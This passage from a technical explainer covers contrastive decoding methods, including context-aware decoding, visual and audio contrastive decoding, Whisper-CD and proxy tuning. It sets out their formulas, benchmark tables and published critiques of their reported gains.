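| "two" | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| "three" | 0.44 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| "NetMessage" | 0.000001 | 0.0000000001 | 9.2 | −4.6 | 4.6 |

Ordinary decoding picks "two", and the ratio alone picks "NetMessage". The full formula picks "three" at α = 1, because the first term penalizes a token that is improbable even with the document. Above about α = 1.85, the ratio outweighs that penalty and the formula picks "NetMessage". The restriction sets the minimum probability at 0.055, a tenth of 0.55. This removes "NetMessage", so the formula picks "three" whether α is 1 or above 1.85.

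The restriction also prevents the subtraction from correcting confident mistakes. If the model gave "two" 0.95 and "three" 0.04 even with the document, "three" would fall below the minimum of 0.095 and could not be chosen at any value of α. Kuang and colleagues' acoustic reranking has the same limit.

Recognizers already have some protection, because their own score stays in the total and engineers tune the subtraction to a modest weight. Dividing the general formula by 1 + α shows how similar the two formulas are. The division doesn't change which token scores highest, and it leaves the score with the evidence minus α/(1 + α) times the score without it. At α = 1 that weight is 0.5, the same as Google's best source weight when both language models had equal weights. The bracket alone corresponds to a weight of 1, which was too high for Google's recognizer.

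### Taking away the document

The World Cup question comes from *Trusting Your Evidence*, by Shi, Han and colleagues (2023). Meta's LLaMA model answered "Two" even with the up-to-date document in its prompt. Their method, context-aware decoding, applies the general formula with the document as the evidence. They set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model's knowledge.

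One test, NQ-SWAP, replaces the correct name in a document with a random one and counts the random name as the right answer. Context-aware decoding raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. On another test, where the model must give a proverb an unusual ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early", its score rose from 25.8 to 50.6 percent. The largest FLAN-T5 model, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved much less. Its NQ-SWAP score rose from 73.0 to 77.1 percent, and its score on the unaltered documents fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent.

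*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) retested the method on newer models. The table shows the percentage of questions that the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered correctly under two scoring methods, which used partly different sets of questions. One required an exact match with the expected answer, and in the other GPT-4o mini judged the meaning.

| Document | Exact match, ordinary | Exact match, contrast | Judge, ordinary | Judge, contrast |
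|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a swapped name (NQ-SWAP) | 50.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 64.0 |
| Restates the right answer | 77.6 | 60.4 | 89.6 | 75.6 |
| Mentions a misleading detail | 36.2 | 11.4 | 51.3 | 32.5 |
| Supports a multi-step answer (HotpotQA) | 43.4 | 53.6 | 86.4 | 80.0 |

The large NQ-SWAP gain from 2023 no longer appears. One likely reason is that the newer model already uses the document far more than LLaMA did, which leaves less to correct. On HotpotQA, the contrast raised the exact-match score by 10 points but lowered the judge's score by 6, so the exact-match gain may reflect how the model phrased its answers more than whether they were right.

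The second row is the strangest because the contrast made the model worse even though the document gives the right answer. One question was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model already gave a high probability to the correct answer, Michael Gambon, and the document confirmed it, but the contrast changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. This resembles the "unicorn" problem. A name that is already very probable without the document can't gain much from it, but an improbable related name can have a high ratio if the document makes it slightly more probable.

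### How far to trust the document

A model scores well on NQ-SWAP by following a document that is wrong. A test with misleading details requires almost the opposite behavior, so no fixed α can be best for both.

Suppose that a model's prior favors the right date over a wrong one by 4 nats, and that a misleading document favors the wrong date by 3 nats. With ordinary decoding, the right date wins by 1 nat. At α = 1, the document's 3 nats double to 6, and the wrong date wins by 2. Any α above 1/3 causes the error. In a similar example from Tao and Agrawal, the model had learned that the United States normalized relations with China on January 1, 1979, but the document mentioned an announcement in 1978. Given the document, the model answered "1978" with or without the contrast, so the document's ordinary weight was already enough to cause the error.

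This formula counts the evidence twice, much as shallow fusion risks counting the prior twice. The extra weight is justified if the model underweights the document, as LLaMA apparently did. If the model already weighs the document correctly, any α above zero makes the answer worse on average.

An adaptive version, AdaCAD, raises α when the document changes the model's predictions a lot and lowers it when the document changes them little. With misleading documents, it avoided most of the drop in accuracy that the fixed α caused. Tao and Agrawal measured exact-match scores of 36.2 percent for ordinary decoding, 31.4 percent for AdaCAD and 11.4 percent for the fixed α. On NQ-SWAP, AdaCAD scored 51.2 percent.

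Their own method mostly stops mixing the two runs. At each token, it follows these rules:

1. If the two runs give similar predictions and the run without the document is confident, use the run without the document.
2. Otherwise, if the run with the document has a clear favorite, use that run.
3. Otherwise, use a contrast.

The third rule applied to only 1 to 2 percent of tokens. In a test on 100 questions of each kind, dropping the contrast left accuracy unchanged on three kinds and raised it from 51 to 52 percent on NQ-SWAP. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing which run to use, and very little from subtraction. It is unclear how well the method resists misleading documents, because the paper reports an exact-match score on them of 66.0 percent in the main results but about 30 percent in a test of the method's settings.

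These rules measure agreement and confidence, not truth. If a document states a falsehood clearly enough to make it the likeliest answer in the second run, the model will repeat it. Deciding whether to trust the document requires other information, such as who wrote it.

### Blurred images

A model that describes images may mention a fork that isn't there because forks often appear next to plates. Visual contrastive decoding is meant to prevent this by adding noise to the image for the second run, on the theory that the model relies more on such associations when the image is unclear. Instead of adding noise, one related method adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and another keeps only the parts of the image that get the least attention from the model.

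These methods became popular because they raised scores on POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) traced the higher scores to a simpler cause, which is that the model answered "yes" more often. Half of the correct answers on POPE are "yes", but on one set of photographs the model LLaVA said "yes" only 39.2 percent of the time. The blurred-image contrast raised that share to 46.4 percent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On a harder set, where LLaVA already said "yes" too often, the contrast raised the share from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent.

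In the second run, where the image was blurred, LLaVA mostly answered "no" instead of hallucinating more objects. Subtracting a distribution that leans toward "no" pushes the final answer toward "yes", and this shift caused the gains. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt produced similar gains. Replacing a recognizer's audio with zeros carries a similar risk.

The plausibility restriction accounts for other gains. Many of the original studies sampled the model's answers at random according to their probabilities. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so random sampling would be wrong about one time in eleven. A cutoff at a tenth of the top probability, here 9.12 percent, removes "yes" and makes the answer right every time. If a study compares a contrastive method with plain random sampling,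 this improvement will appear to come from the subtraction, although greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would have done as well.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to captions in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They found that greedy decoding accounted for most of the reported improvement in the three models they tested. The contrast raised the scores of objects that weren't in the picture about as often as it lowered them. When they replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size and kept the plausibility restriction, the captions were at least as accurate.

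They also checked whether the contrast could distinguish a false "yes" from a true one. The blurred image scored 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. The method that keeps the least important parts of the image scored 0.691, but it pushed both false and true answers further toward "yes", the false ones by less. For these image methods, the evidence that subtraction removes a harmful prior is very weak.

### Missing and damaged audio

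Results for audio are better, though they depend heavily on the model. In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared four contrasts on questions about recordings. Their baseline was greedy decoding, so the plausibility restriction can't explain the gains. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two most effective contrasts on SAKURA, which asks about animals, emotions, speakers' genders and languages.

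| Model | Greedy decoding | Audio removed in second run | Noise added in second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 69.6 | 82.7 | 77.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 75.0 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 |

On MMAU, a test that needs more reasoning, Audio Flamingo 3's score fell from 75.0 to 73.9 percent with the audio removed and to 72.8 percent with noise.

To explain the differences, the researchers sorted each model's wrong answers by type. Qwen2.5-Omni's wrong answers often stated that there was no audio or that the model was only guessing. The contrasts corrected 41 percent of the answers that denied there was audio and 34 percent of those described as guesses, but only about a fifth of the confident wrong answers. Nearly all of the other two models' errors were confident ones. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni tends to produce words such as "Hmm" and "Sorry", so subtracting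 its no-audio predictions makes hesitation less likely. Much of the improvement therefore comes from suppressing refusals, which does help someone who wants an answer. Giving the evidence more weight should also correct a confident bias toward a wrong answer, but most of those errors remained.

*Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (2026) describes a library of 105 ways to damage a recording, including playing it backward and shuffling short blocks of it. *Temporal Contrastive Decoding* (2026) blurs the sound over time and applies the contrast mainly when the model is uncertain and is attending to the audio.

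For transcription, *Whisper-CD* (Ahn, Chae and colleagues, 2026) uses three damaged versions of the audio at once. One has added noise, one is silent, and one starts seven seconds late, so the sound no longer matches the text so far. The program averages the exponentials of the three sets of scores, takes the logarithm, and subtracts the result in the general formula. The silent run is the same as the zeroing estimate of a recognizer's internal language model.

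The researchers tested it on long recordings, which Whisper transcribes in 30-second segments, with the text of each segment in the prompt for the next. These are word error rates in percent for the faster version of Whisper large-v3:

| Method | Interviews (CORAAL) | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 38.75 | 12.93 |
| Beam search, five candidates | 22.65 | 17.50 |
| Contrast with silence only | 18.99 | 21.62 |
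| Contrast with all three | 14.43 | 10.11 |

Much of the gain came from breaking repetition loops. Suppose the next word of a loop is almost certain with or without the audio, so its score is about 0. If the right word has a probability of 0.01 with the audio and one in a million without it, its score at α = 1 is −4.6 + 9.2, or 4.6, and the loop ends. If its probability with the audio is only one in ten thousand, its score is −4.6 and the loop continues. This fits the results for the full-sized Whisper large-v3, which fell into deeper loops. Contrast cut its error rate on the interviews from 208.76 to 45.77 percent, which was still higher than the faster version's rate without contrast.

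These gains are probably larger than most users would get. The researchers turned off Whisper's usual safeguard, which transcribes a segment again with more randomness if the first attempt looks faulty. They also kept passing text from one segment to the next, which they found raised the full-sized model's error rate on the interviews by more than 190 points. The headline results also match those from the best α for each collection, which was 1.0 for the interviews, 1.5 for the TED talks and 0.5 for a set of earnings calls.

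The method can also fail completely. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) reports a test on a CTC recognizer that had learned to give the same output when parts of the audio were missing. Subtracting its predictions from masked audio raised the word error rate at every strength tested. Those predictions were much the same as the normal ones, with added noise, so they contained no separate prior to remove.

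### Putting another prior in its place

Unlike the density ratio method, most of the methods above subtract a prior without adding a new one. This does little harm as long as the first term keeps some of the old prior in the score, but a score with no prior can't be relied on to judge grammar or how common things are.

Proxy tuning does supply a replacement. It gives a large base model the effects of fine-tuning without changing its weights, using a small model that developers can afford to fine-tune:

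score(token) = log P_large(token) + log P_small tuned(token) − log P_small untuned(token)

This is the density ratio formula with different models. The small tuned model replaces the recognizer, its untuned version is the source prior, and the large base model is the target prior. Subtracting the untuned model's term from the tuned model's removes the small model's prior and leaves what it learned in fine-tuning.

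For example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" might be followed by one of three tokens. An untuned model may continue with another question, which starts with "What".

| Token | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Large, untuned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| "What" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

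Fine-tuning taught the small model to answer the question, but it still prefers "Sydney" by three to one. It had the same preference before fine-tuning, so the preference cancels in the ratio. The combined model therefore answers the question, and its choice of city comes from the large model.

The log ratio is also the implicit reward divided by β, so the formula resembles the optimum of KL-regularized training with the large model as the reference. Applied to whole answers, the formula would match that optimum exactly if the small model had reached its own optimum. But proxy tuning rescales the probabilities at every token, so the distribution of its answers only approximates the optimum.

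The ratio reflects everything fine-tuning changed, including mistakes. If the training examples had taught the small model that the capital was Sydney, the ratio would raise the score of "Sydney" and could override the large model's correct answer. Like any ratio between small probabilities, it can also be huge for a token that both small models give almost no probability, but that token is chosen only if the large model gives it a reasonable probability.
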